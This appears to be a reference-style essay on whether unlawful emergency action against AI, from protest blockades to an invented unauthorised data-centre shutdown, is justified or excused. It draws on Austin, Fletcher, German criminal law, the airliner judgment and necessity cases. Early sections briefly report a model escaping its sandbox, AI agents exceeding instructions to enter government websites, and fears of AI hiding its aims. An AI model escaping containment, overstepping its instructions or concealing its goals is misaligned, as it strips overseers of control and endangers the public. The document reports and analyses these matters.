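# Justification, excuse and submission to punishment after emergency action against AI

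## What emergency action against AI is, and what can be asked about it afterwards

Emergency action against AI is an act that breaks the law, or overrides the consent of the people it affects, to prevent a catastrophe the actor expects AI to cause. It could be as small as a protester blocking an AI company's doorway or as large as a minister closing a country's computing centres without statutory authority. Courts and philosophers have long debated the case of a man who pulls down his neighbour's house to stop a fire, and political theorists have debated rulers who set the law aside in a crisis. Very few writers have asked how someone who acted against AI should answer for it afterwards, so most of what can be said comes from applying these older arguments to AI, where they sometimes fit poorly.

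### Why some people expect a catastrophe

The fear is that developers will build an AI system more capable than people and then lose control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has made this case for some two decades, set out the reasoning again in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Engineers build a modern AI system by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. Nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation, and methods of control that work on today's systems may fail on much stronger ones. Engineers normally discover such failures by trial and error, but Yudkowsky thinks the first serious error here could leave no chance to correct it, because a system cleverer than its makers might hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

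People inside the industry have said similar things. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman, now the head of OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a thread that Jacob Coxon wrote in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that one of Anthropic's safety researchers put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential early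 paper on AI safety, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These figures are personal judgements, and other people in the field dispute them. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) notes that the dispute over whether the scenarios are plausible at all has intensified since several executives endorsed slowing the technology down. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though one can want a slower pace without expecting extinction. A 10% chance of disaster spread over ten years, unlike a disaster due within days, leaves time for legislation.

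Some recent events look more like the second. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. In September the company paused again after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, got into government websites without authorisation (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Both episodes fell far short of extinction, but they were failures of control of roughly the sort that the argument predicts, and in both the company lawfully stopped its own work.

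### The idea of a pivotal act

If any developer anywhere might build the fatal system, stopping some of them is not enough, so a few writers have asked whether a single actor could stop them all. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a single actor's step that is large enough to end, or greatly reduce, the danger from AI for everyone. Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI safety, defines the term more grandly in its entry *Pivotal act*, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

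The entry deliberately keeps the term narrow, because people who want their own project to count will be tempted to argue that it could help in some roundabout way. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market qualifies. It is like dealing through a pack of cards that contains a few aces, where a black ace means ruin and a red ace means safety. A card that slows the dealing by 1% makes no important difference, but one that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game goes on.

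Until late 2021, "pivotal" could describe catastrophes as well as rescues; since then, researchers have used it only for rescues. The term was spreading fast in late 2021, and *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later forum post, attributes its loose usage to people who picked it up from context and never read Arbital's entry. They tend to miss that the definition doesn't mention force or lawbreaking. Arbital's examples include a way of making people far more intelligent.

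Yudkowsky nonetheless thinks the realistic candidates are frightening. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he wrote that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Anything that can stop every other group from building a dangerous system must be very powerful, so nobody can count on its weakness to make it safe.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. It starts from the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but leaves the other projects running, one of them will sooner or later build an unsafe one. The first group should therefore use its AI to shut the others down by force.

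Critch mostly accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Before a company reaches AGI, it will develop surprising abilities that it can show to influential people who had doubted them. Those people can then help to bring in regulation. The argument for force assumes that the company must do the whole job alone, at the last minute.

His other complaint is that the intention itself does harm, much of it years before anyone acts on it and even if no one ever does. An organisation that plans to shut down its rivals has to hire people who accept an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Such people will cooperate badly with outsiders and, as the team grows, will start to suspect one another. If they get the powerful technology, they will feel pressed to use it before somebody stops them. Meanwhile, the rivals hear of the plan from staff who change jobs, so they fear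 for their own safety and race harder.

Critch does not object to humanity having a way to switch off a runaway system in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to hold that power themselves. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that several states and companies each carry out part of the change, so that no single institution imposes it on the rest.

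One reader objected under Critch's first post that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which most institutions do not share their worry, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Under the second post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the worldwide defence system Critch had sketched, and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. He added that a proposal can sound gentler than its rivals merely because it is vaguer. The disagreement is largely about whether evidence can persuade governments to act in time. The heads of AI companies now publicly ask for a slowdown, which gives Critch some support, though their requests bind nobody. His point about intentions would still hold if governments could not be persuaded, but the considerations against it would then be much stronger.

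Some who think that a small group may have to act also think that the group should end the immediate danger and then leave the larger questions about the future to some better process, without settling them in its own favour.

### Who might act

Emergency action need not be pivotal, and nothing people have so far done out of fear of AI has come close to being pivotal. Protesters have the least power of those who might act. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, profiled two protest groups after the attack on Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, who had a manifesto warning of human extinction, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, and said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two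 years earlier and posted 34 messages there. Other protesters have blockaded OpenAI's offices and gone on trial for it. A blockade and a firebombing can both meet the definition of emergency action, which is a good reason not to let the term imply a moral judgement.

Employees of the companies know more and can do more. Coxon lawfully resigned and warned the public. Critch worried instead about employees willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good. He wrote in the sequel that a chief executive who hires such people has to wonder when they will do the same to him.

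Officials and states can do more than anyone else. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty powers would destroy it. This would be law enforcement among the signatories, but a country that never signed would not have consented to it.

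In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written in response to the attack on Altman, he gives two reasons for confining force to the law. The first is that lawful force is predictable, so people can learn the rules and avoid it, whereas anyone may reasonably fear force that could come from anywhere. The second is that unlawful violence would not work. He argues that if one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and carry on, and that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, slightly later. The essay relies mostly on the second reason, which is sound for attacks on individuals but doesn't apply to an act that would work. The first reason still applies to such an act, but one reader questioned how neatly it separates states from everyone else. He argued that when Parliament took up arms against Charles I, its legitimacy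 came from its fidelity to rules that the Crown was breaking, not from its standing as part of the state. An official who acts outside her powers is a difficult case for both the essay's argument and the reader's, because she speaks for the state but nobody could have predicted her order from the rules.

### The shutdown case

Suppose the head of a national computing agency comes to believe that an AI system in training is about to escape its developers' control. She has no legal authority to close anything, but she orders all of the country's large AI data centres shut down for ten days. Three hospital patients die and businesses lose $4 billion.

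The example is invented, and it comes in four variants:

- (a) The danger was real and no lawful route remained.
- (b) The danger was real and a lawful route existed, but terror and exhaustion kept her from seeing it.
- (c) She had no good grounds for her belief.
- (d) Nobody can ever establish whether the danger was real.

In (a) and (b) the order must also have worked, because otherwise Yudkowsky's objection about futility would be enough to settle the question. Even then it is not a pivotal act, since an order covering one country for ten days does not affect research elsewhere. Variant (c) depends on her evidence, not on the outcome. An official who acts on a rumour has no good grounds, even if the rumour is true. Variant (d) is probably the most likely in real life, because a prevented catastrophe leaves much the same traces as one that was never coming, and she has switched off the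 system that might have shown which it was.

She would very likely call her situation a supreme emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer uses this term for a danger so imminent, and of such an unusual and horrible kind, that a political community may override rules it otherwise treats as binding. The standard example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the early 1940s. But Walzer had in mind a whole community facing defeat in war, and she is one official who has not asked her community. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* takes up the further difficulty of whether one's enemies may use the same plea.

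People who ask whether she was "justified" may be asking one of several different questions, and answering one often doesn't settle the others.

1. Was the act right? This concerns the order itself, given the danger and the alternatives. A justification is a reason for thinking that an act which is normally wrong was permissible or right in the circumstances, and (a) is where she has the best claim to one.
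2. Is she to blame? In (b) she overlooked a lawful route, so the order looks wrong, but few people think clearly in terror. An excuse is a reason not to blame her, or to blame her less, for an act that remains wrong.
3. Must she explain herself? The patients' families might be entitled to an account of what she knew and why she gave the order, even if nobody blames her once they have heard it. Philosophers call this duty answerability.
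4. Must she pay? Somebody has lost $4 billion, and no official has that much, so part of the question is whether the public should pay for a rescue it did not order.
5. Should a court convict her? A conviction declares her guilty in public, and a legal system may hesitate to declare that of someone who saved the country, or to announce that officials may do as she did.
6. Should the state punish her? A court can convict and then impose a light sentence or none. Exhaustion might count as mitigation, which lowers the penalty and leaves both the wrong and the guilt in place.
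7. Had she the right to decide? This is the question of legitimacy, and she could fail it in (a), with every fact on her side, because nobody had given her the decision. It matters beyond her own case: where many people are each able to act alone, the one who most overrates the danger is the likeliest to move first, a problem that goes by the name of the unilateralist's curse.

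## The difference between a justified act and an excused one

J. L. Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, gave the distinction between justification and excuse its standard modern form. Someone who justifies her act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses her act admits that it was bad but accepts only part of the responsibility, or none.

Austin, an Oxford philosopher, thought that the words people use to excuse themselves preserve distinctions that theorists overlook. Suppose you go to shoot your own donkey and kill your neighbour's. If you thought his donkey was yours, you shot it by mistake; if the donkeys moved as you fired, you shot it by accident. Austin also noticed that action can go wrong at several stages. A commander may have excellent intelligence and excellent principles and still adopt a disastrous plan because he doesn't see how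 the principles apply to the facts. Something similar happens in variant (b) of the shutdown case, where the official may know that a judge could order the data centres to close but be too terrified to see this as a way out.

Almost any excuse fails if the act is grave enough. In Austin's example, a person can plead inadvertence for treading on a snail but not for treading on a baby. Terror and exhaustion might therefore excuse the official for ten days of lost business but not for three deaths.

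Justifications and excuses both clear the person who has them. In *Excuses, Excuses*, the philosopher Marcia Baron contrasts them with diplomatic immunity, which stops a prosecution without clearing anybody. She also distinguishes excusing from forgiving and pardoning. If the government pardoned the official, it would spare her the penalty without saying that she had done right or was blameless.

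### Where theorists draw the line

George Fletcher, in the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, divides criminal liability into three questions that a court takes in order: whether the act broke a criminal prohibition, whether the breach was unlawful or something justified it, and whether this person is accountable for it. Killing a fly needs no justification, because no prohibition covers it. Killing an attacker in self-defence does break a prohibition, and people regret the death even though the killing was lawful. (Some philosophers go further and think a person can do wrong in doing what was right all things considered, which is the problem of dirty hands.) Like the defender, the official in (a) did something that needed justifying, in her case to the hospitals and businesses, even if her order was justified.

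Fletcher considers excuses only in the last of his questions, after establishing that the act was wrong. In the companion entry, *Excuse*, he explains most of them by pressure. Insanity, a threat or starvation can interfere with someone's choice so much that it would be unfair to expect her to resist. Fletcher (1974) had earlier explained this in terms of character in *The Individualization of Excusing Conditions*, arguing that an act done under such pressure doesn't show what kind of person the actor is, so punishing her for it seems unjust.

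John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, disagreed with the appeal to character. He argued that an excused person reasoned and felt as well as we can demand of someone in her position, rather than being overwhelmed by circumstances, but still acted wrongly. The standard therefore varies with the role. A firefighter who runs from a blaze has a worse excuse than a passer-by who runs. This makes (b) harder for the official than for a junior engineer, since the head of a national agency ought to know what legal powers exist and stay calm enough to use them.

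Gardner also held that an act is justified only if there is a good enough reason for it and the actor acts for that reason. Fletcher similarly requires the actor to know of the justifying facts and act on them. In his example, a patient who is annoyed about the bill hits a doctor who is secretly about to kill him. The blow saves the patient's life, but he can't claim self-defence because he didn't know he was in danger. By the same reasoning, an official who closed the data centres to get revenge on one of the companies would have no justification, even if she happened to prevent a catastrophe.

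Kent Greenawalt, a law professor at Columbia, argued for a looser test in his 1984 article "The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse." *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* (Hurd 1999) criticizes that article. As Hurd describes Greenawalt's view, an act is justified if it was warranted, meaning that the actor had good reasons for it at the time, and excused if it was unwarranted but the actor is not to blame. On this view, a firefighter who burns down a row of houses to make a firebreak is justified if he reasonably believed that nothing else would save the town, even if the forest fire dies out before it reaches the gap. Hurd replies that an act is justified only if the best moral theory permits it, whatever the actor believes, and that the actor's beliefs instead determine how culpable she is.

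Baron (2005), in *Justifications and excuses*, traces much of the disagreement to an ambiguity in the phrase "his action was justified". It can mean that he was justified in doing it, a judgement about him and his reasons, or that a usually forbidden act was in fact permissible here.

Greenawalt and Baron hold that a reasonable mistake can justify an act, because the actor did what her evidence supported. Fletcher, Gardner and Hurd hold that it can only excuse the act, because even a reasonable false belief gives nobody a right to injure an innocent person.

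In the shutdown case this matters most for (d), where nobody can ever establish whether the danger was real. If justification depends on the facts, courts and historians can never say whether the official was justified, but if it depends on her evidence, they can judge her by the evidence she had when she gave the order. Greenawalt's approach also justifies considerably more people, since it includes everyone who reasonably believes in a danger that doesn't exist.

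### Four practical tests

Justification and excuse both end in acquittal, but which plea succeeded once mattered a great deal to the defendant. Under the old common law, a man who killed an opponent in a brawl because he had no other way to survive was excused. He escaped execution but forfeited his property, whereas a man who killed a criminal attacker was justified and kept it. That forfeiture no longer exists, and the distinction now mostly affects people other than the defendant.

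Whether others may help the actor depends on whether the act is justified or excused. Fletcher treats justifications as universal, so if the threatened person may fight off an attacker, anyone else who knows the facts may do so too. An excuse covers only the person under pressure. In (a), a deputy who knows what the official knows may therefore pass on the order, and may give it himself if she collapses. In (b), a deputy who is calm enough to see the lawful route must not help her and should tell her about that route instead. A deputy as frightened as she is might have an excuse of his own.

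Universality is awkward in (a), because if the facts make the shutdown right for anyone who knows them, they seem to make it right for a systems engineer or a protester too. Fletcher raises the same difficulty about the Alaska oil pipeline. Some judges might think that blowing it up would do less harm than leaving it in place, and he asks why a private citizen shouldn't then act on that judgement. He answers that this would undermine the legislature's authority to decide such things, so the law accepts the plea only when the danger is imminent. Whether the right person acted is a question of legitimacy, which the universality test doesn't address.

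**May the victims resist?** The law generally allows self-defence only against unlawful force. A person may not resist lawful arrest, but anyone may fight off an insane attacker, because the attack is wrong even though the attacker is not to blame. So in (b) the companies may refuse to close and may keep the agency's inspectors out. In (a) they must give way, if Fletcher is right that it is logically impossible for both sides in a conflict to be justified.

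Greenawalt thought that both sides of a conflict are quite often justified. Suppose a woman shoots at a man circling her house because she reasonably believes he has come to kill her, when he is there to read the meter. She is warranted in shooting, and so is he if he shoots back. A closer parallel is an inmate who runs from a serious threat of violence, meaning to surrender once he is safe, and a guard who tries to stop him without knowing his reasons. Fletcher concludes that since the guard may stop the inmate, the escape can only be excused. Greenawalt concludes that both may be justified. The security guard at the data centre in (a) is in much the same position as the prison guard, because he knows nothing about an escaping AI and sees only an official with no legal authority at the door. Greenawalt's view implies that he is right to block her, while Fletcher's implies that he is wrong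 to do so but excused by his ignorance.

The hospital patients are a harder case, because they might know everything and still resist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, asks the same question about a bomber crew whose raid is morally justified but will infringe the rights of people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm. Suppose an engineer could save one of the three patients by defying the order and restoring the computing that her ward depends on. It is hard to believe that she must accept his inaction merely because the order was right. It is much easier to believe that the company training the dangerous system must comply, because it is the source of the danger and can end it. The test therefore gives different answers for different victims of the same order, which it should not do if "justified" were a single property of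 the act.

**Are helpers guilty?** Helpers are not guilty in (a), because there was no crime to assist. In (b), the official committed an unlawful act for which a court cannot blame her. Fletcher would convict a helper who has no excuse himself, such as someone who shouts encouragement at an attacker who later turns out to be insane and is acquitted. Similarly, a technician who carried out the official's order knowing that a judge was available could be convicted even though the official was acquitted.

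Most of her staff would be in neither position. They received an order from the head of the agency and had no reason to doubt her authority to give it. The Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws that many American states have drawn on, gives a defence to someone who carries out a superior's order without knowing that it is unlawful. Fletcher notes that it is unclear whether this defence is a justification or an excuse.

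**May the next person do the same?** In Fletcher's account, justifications rest on rules addressed to the public, which create exceptions to a prohibition. Excuses rest on rules addressed to judges and juries, which leave the prohibition unchanged. If a court acquits someone because she didn't know the law, and she then does the same thing again, she is plainly guilty. An acquittal in (b) would therefore not permit the next official to do the same. If the court acquitted in (a) and gave its reasons, it would tell every official that she may close the data centres when the danger is real and no lawful route remains.

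The next official will believe the danger is real but won't know for certain. On Hurd's account, she may act only if she turns out to be right, which gives her little guidance when she has to decide. On Greenawalt's, she may act whenever she has good reasons, which gives her better guidance but also permits some shutdowns over dangers that never existed. When dozens of people hold sincere and conflicting beliefs about AI, a court that acquits one of them as justified would need to specify carefully what counted as a good reason.

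### How sharp the line is

The cases of the meter reader and the prison guard led Greenawalt to doubt that any test sorts every defence correctly. He pointed out that justifications depend partly on what the actor believed, while excuses often have an objective element. For example, a defendant who pleads that someone threatened her must usually show that a person of reasonable firmness would also have given in. He thought that making the law more exact would do more harm than good, because it would demand more precision than the concepts allow and make juries' work harder. In *Distinguishing Justifications from Excuses* (1986), Greenawalt returned to the question of why the line is so hard to draw in law.

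Others have shared the doubt. According to the textbook section *§ 17.05 Justification versus Excuse*, the drafters of the Model Penal Code doubted that they could draw sensible lines and thought that the added complexity would outweigh any benefits. *Unjustified*, an essay in a Michigan law journal, argues that decades of scholarship have brought no practical consensus about the concepts or about where individual defences belong. *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024) raises a more philosophical worry, that one could restate any excuse as a justification. If the official in (b) did all that anyone could ask of a terrified person, one could say that her act was permissible for someone in her state. The paper finds this worry especially pressing for accounts like Gardner's, on which an excuse means meeting a lower standard than a justification requires.

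In variant (b), whether the official is justified or merely excused can depend on how hard the lawful route was to find. If a calm official with the same information would have found it, the order was unwarranted and she has at most an excuse. If even a careful lawyer would have missed it, her fear did not cause the mistake, and Greenawalt would have to call her justified, though Fletcher would still call her excused. They would agree that she should go free, but disagree about whether the companies had been entitled to resist her and whether a better-informed technician is guilty.

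### Sections 34 and 35 of the German criminal code

German law puts the two pleas in neighbouring sections. Section 34, in the 2013 English text on the University of Nottingham's *Necessity* page, covers a person who commits an offence to avert an imminent danger to life, limb, freedom, honour, property or another legal interest, whether the danger is to herself or to someone else. She "does not act unlawfully" if she cannot avert the danger in any other way, the interest she protects substantially outweighs the one she harms, and her act is an adequate means of averting the danger.

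Section 35, as presented on the University of Nottingham's *Duress* page, sets a narrower limit on whom the actor may save and contains no weighing test. The danger must be to life, limb or freedom, and it must threaten the actor, a relative or someone close to her. Her act remains unlawful, but she "acts without guilt". The plea fails if one could have expected her to accept the danger, in particular because she had caused it or was under a special legal duty to face it.

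The German Supreme Court recognised a general justification of this kind in 1927, and the legislature wrote it into the code that took effect in 1975. English courts have been less willing to grant either plea. In 1884 two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, stood trial for killing a companion and eating him to stay alive, and the court held that hunger neither justified nor excused the killing. A German court would also have rejected the justification, because one life doesn't outweigh another, but it would then have considered an excuse under section 35.

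In the shutdown case, section 34 fits (a) fairly well for the $4 billion. The three deaths are a problem, since German lawyers generally refuse to weigh one number of lives against another. They also disagree about whether an official acting for the state may use section 34 at all, because allowing it would let any office enlarge its own powers by pleading necessity.

In (b), section 34 does not apply because there was another way to avert the danger. Section 35 also requires that there was no other way, but a further clause excuses someone who wrongly believes that she meets the section's conditions, if she could not have avoided the mistake. A German court would therefore have to decide whether the official, in her condition, could have found out about the lawful route. It might also ask whether facing this sort of crisis was part of her job.

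The wording of section 35 seems to cover her, even though it is limited to relatives and close friends and she acted for the whole country, because people who expect AI to kill everyone expect it to kill their children. Fletcher explains the limit by saying that someone who steps in for strangers is thought to choose freely, and so is not under the kind of pressure that would excuse the act. The drafters presumably did not consider dangers that threaten everybody at once.

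### The hijacked airliner

The best-known German dispute about the two paragraphs concerns shooting down aircraft. The German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a January 2003 incident in which an armed man in a small plane threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone was going to use to kill people, if nothing else would avert the danger. Six frequent flyers challenged the provision on the ground that the state might use it to kill them deliberately. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* and declared the provision void.

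The court's main reason was human dignity. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens. If the state kills them to save people on the ground, it treats them as objects in its rescue operation and denies them the value that every person has. In a commentary, the constitutional lawyer Oliver Lepsius read the judgment as definitely forbidding the state to weigh the lives in the plane against those in the target area.

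The government's defenders suggested that people who board a plane consent to the risk of being shot down, which the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also suggested that the passengers were doomed anyway, and the court answered that dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live. Some had argued that the passengers had become part of the weapon, but the court found that this denied that they were human beings. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may only use means that the constitution allows.

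Uncertainty made matters worse. A pilots' association told the court that interceptors can learn very little about what is happening inside another plane, even in good weather, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain guesswork to the end. The 2003 incident supported this, since the man circling Frankfurt turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands.

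The court did not object in principle to shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers. They had created the danger, could end it at any time, and were being held responsible for their own choices.

Some of this reasoning applies to the official in (a). Like the hijackers, the company whose system is about to escape created the danger, though it may have meant no harm. The patients resemble the passengers, and on the court's reasoning the official could not rely on the argument that they would have died in the catastrophe anyway. In her favour, she did not aim at the patients, and her order could have fully succeeded even if all three had lived, whereas shooting down an airliner almost always kills the passengers. The court also left open whether people might owe their lives to the community when an attack aims to destroy the community and its legal order, because a hijacked plane does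 not threaten that. An AI system that could end the country might come closer to such an attack, but the court has never had to decide the question.

The court also expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave or carried out such an order anyway, and German lawyers still disagree about the pilot. After the judgment, it is hard to argue that section 34 justifies his act. Section 35 would cover him only if someone close to him were in the stadium below. Some scholars therefore propose an excuse, not found in the code, for a person who cannot fulfil all of his conflicting duties. The idea goes back to trials after the Second World War of doctors who had put some psychiatric patients on the lists for the Nazi killing programme to keep others off them. The courts did not accept that this was lawful, but in some cases they left the doctors unpunished.

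Supporters of excusing the pilot say that if he fires to prevent far more deaths, he shows no contempt for the law or the passengers, and that nobody could honestly have demanded that he stand by. Opponents reply that excuses are meant for the opposite case, because he is saving strangers from a danger that isn't his own and his judgement is intact. They also fear that an unwritten excuse would in effect allow what the court had rejected.

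Franz Josef Jung, then defence minister, gave the opponents some help in 2007 when he announced that he would order a shoot-down if there were no other way, and appealed to this same unwritten emergency plea. An association of fighter crews advised its members not to obey. Under the test about helpers, the advice was sound. If the minister has only an excuse, the shooting is still a crime. German soldiers may not obey an order to commit a crime, and the pilot would need an excuse of his own.

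Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015) puts such a pilot on trial and asks the audience for a verdict. When German television showed a film version in 2016, about 87% of the viewers who voted acquitted him. Thomas Fischer, a senior criminal judge, complained that the play obscured the most important possibility, that a court can find the shooting unlawful and still find the pilot not guilty. The vote can't show whether viewers thought the shooting was lawful or thought it was unlawful but excused the pilot.

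### Why an excuse is hard to plan

Suppose that the official had planned the act instead of panicking. A year earlier she had drafted the order, chosen the staff who would carry it out and decided what would lead her to give it. When the day comes she is terrified, as anyone would be, but she can hardly say that terror made her do it, since she would have done the same thing calmly.

Fletcher argues that an excuse depends on the act being in some sense involuntary. If someone breaks the law expecting to be excused, that expectation is a good argument against excusing her, because it shows that she weighed the consequences and chose to act. Very different legal systems also refuse to let people manufacture their own defences. A man who gets drunk to give himself the nerve to kill his enemy, and a plea afterwards, cannot use his drunkenness as a defence. Someone on hunger strike who steals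 bread cannot plead starvation. Likewise, a group that prepared for years to act against AI could not rely on the dread it had cultivated in its members as an excuse.

Serious lawyers think the airliner pilot might be excused, although he is trained and calm and acts deliberately for people he has never met. He therefore seems to be a counterexample to the idea that excuses are only for people overwhelmed by fear. The most likely explanation is that the excuse rests on his dilemma rather than his state of mind. He did not choose to be the one in the cockpit, he had only minutes and no third option, and either choice would leave people dead whom he had a duty to protect.

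That would help someone who thinks clearly in a crisis that others have forced on her. It would help a planner much less, because she chose her position, had months to warn people or ask for legal powers, and formed her intention before any dilemma arose. What counts against her is that she decided beforehand to break the law and counted on leniency for it. Preparation alone cannot disqualify her, since an air force pilot who trains to intercept planes is also prepared. Jung's announcement had the same fault as the planner's decision. If a government tells its pilots in advance that courts will excuse them, the pilots will treat the excuse as permission, which the Constitutional Court said no legislature could give.

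A planner can still be excused for a mistake. On Fletcher's account, ignorance excuses even when the person was under no pressure, and a careful person may prepare for years, act on excellent evidence and still be wrong. But nobody can plan to rely on this excuse, because she would have to expect to be mistaken. The excuse also doesn't help the official in (c), who had no good grounds.

Anyone who plans emergency action against AI, including a pivotal act, therefore has to defend it mainly as justified. In court, she would usually make that defense by pleading necessity, and her months of preparation would again count against her because they suggest that she had time to try something lawful.

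## How courts treat a plea of necessity

Starving sailors, escaped prisoners, anti-war protesters and a man who wanted to rescue chickens have all argued in English or American courts that they had to break the law. Judges have rejected most of these pleas, and no court is known to have accepted one from someone who feared AI. The judges' reasons count heavily against a protester outside an AI company, but much less against the official in the shutdown case.

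### The *Mignonette*

In July 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic on its way from England to Australia. Its crew of four escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. By the eighteenth day they had gone seven days without food and five without water. The captain, Tom Dudley, and the mate, Edwin Stephens, suggested killing the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was about 17 and had fallen ill. The fourth man, Edmund Brooks, would not agree. Two days later Dudley killed the boy with Stephens's approval, and all three men ate him. A ship picked them up four days later.

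Dudley told the authorities in England what had happened, apparently because he thought the custom of the sea protected him. The trial judge wanted a ruling on the law, so he asked the jury to find only the facts. The jurors found that the men would probably have starved if they had not eaten Parker, that Parker would probably have died before them anyway, and that they had no reasonable prospect of rescue. They also found that there was no more need to kill Parker than to kill any of the others. In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, five judges led by the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Coleridge, held that the killing was murder.

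Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" If the law allowed the plea, the killer would decide whose life to take and would have every reason to decide in his own favour. Dudley and Stephens had picked the weakest person in the boat. Coleridge conceded that judges must sometimes set standards they could not meet themselves, but he thought sympathy for the men was a matter for the Crown's mercy and no reason to change the definition of murder. The court sentenced them to death, and the Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

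Coleridge's question is hard for the official to answer, because she also decided alone that other people must bear the harm. His worry about self-interest applies less to her, since she gained only what everyone else gained and did not choose which patients would die. English judges have since given some weight to whether anyone chose the victim. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker girl, because both would otherwise have died within months. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity. He distinguished Dudley's case because nobody had to select the weaker twin, whose condition already meant that she could not survive. The judges meant the decision to be very narrow, but it suggests that an English court would not have to reject the official's plea merely because three people died.

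### The Model Penal Code and California's instruction

American law allows the plea more broadly, at least on paper. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962, treats necessity as a general justification. Conduct is justifiable if the actor believes it necessary to avoid a harm or evil to herself or someone else, and if that harm is greater than the one the law she broke is meant to prevent. The plea fails if the law already provides for the particular situation, or if the legislature has plainly excluded it. According to the drafters' commentary, the plea can cover killing, as when someone breaches a dike, knowing that the water will flood a farm, because there is no other way to save a whole town.

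The section does not require the danger to be imminent, though some states added that requirement in their own versions. New York limits the defence to emergency measures against an imminent injury. The actor's belief does not have to be reasonable either. If she was careless in forming it, she loses the defence only for offences that a person can commit through carelessness. The official in (b) overlooked a lawful route. If a careful person in her position would plainly have seen it, she could be guilty of negligent homicide over the three patients, but she could still escape conviction for deliberately interfering with the companies' property.

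California has no statute on necessity. Its courts developed the defence case by case, and trial judges explain it to jurors with a standard text, number 3403 in the state's criminal jury instructions. A 2026 appeal decision, which the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) reproduces, sets out six elements. The defence requires that

1. the defendant broke the law to stop a significant evil,
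2. she had no adequate alternative,
3. the danger she created was no greater than the one she averted,
4. she sincerely believed that she had to act,
5. her belief was a reasonable one, and
6. she had not played a substantial part in causing the emergency.

The *DxE Amicus Brief*, a filing from the same litigation, quotes the jury instruction as also requiring that the defendant "acted in an emergency", an important addition to the list.

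In California, the defendant must prove that each element is more likely true than not. Under the Model Penal Code, she only has to produce some evidence for the defence, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. This difference could decide variant (d), the unprovable case. A Californian jury that took the third element literally would have to compare the danger she created with the danger she avoided, and she could not prove that she had avoided any. Under the Code, she would have a good chance of acquittal, because the prosecution would have to disprove a defence that depends on what she believed.

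Many pleas of necessity never reach a jury. In California, the judge first decides whether the defendant has offered substantial evidence on all six elements. If any element lacks such evidence, the judge may refuse to instruct the jury on necessity and may exclude evidence relevant only to that defense.

The California courts also describe the defence as a public policy choice to spare someone punishment even though the prosecution has proved the crime. This fits awkwardly with the idea of justification, because it sounds more like mercy than a finding that the defendant did the right thing. It also helps explain why the same courts call the defence very limited.

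### Protesters who plead necessity

In 1989 about thirty people went into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted that American tax money should stay out of El Salvador, splashed fake blood on the counters and carpet, and stopped the office's work. Gregory Schoon and two others argued at their trial that they had acted to prevent bloodshed in El Salvador, where the United States was supporting the government in a civil war. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld their convictions and ruled, more broadly than it needed to, that necessity is never a defense for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the object of the protest.

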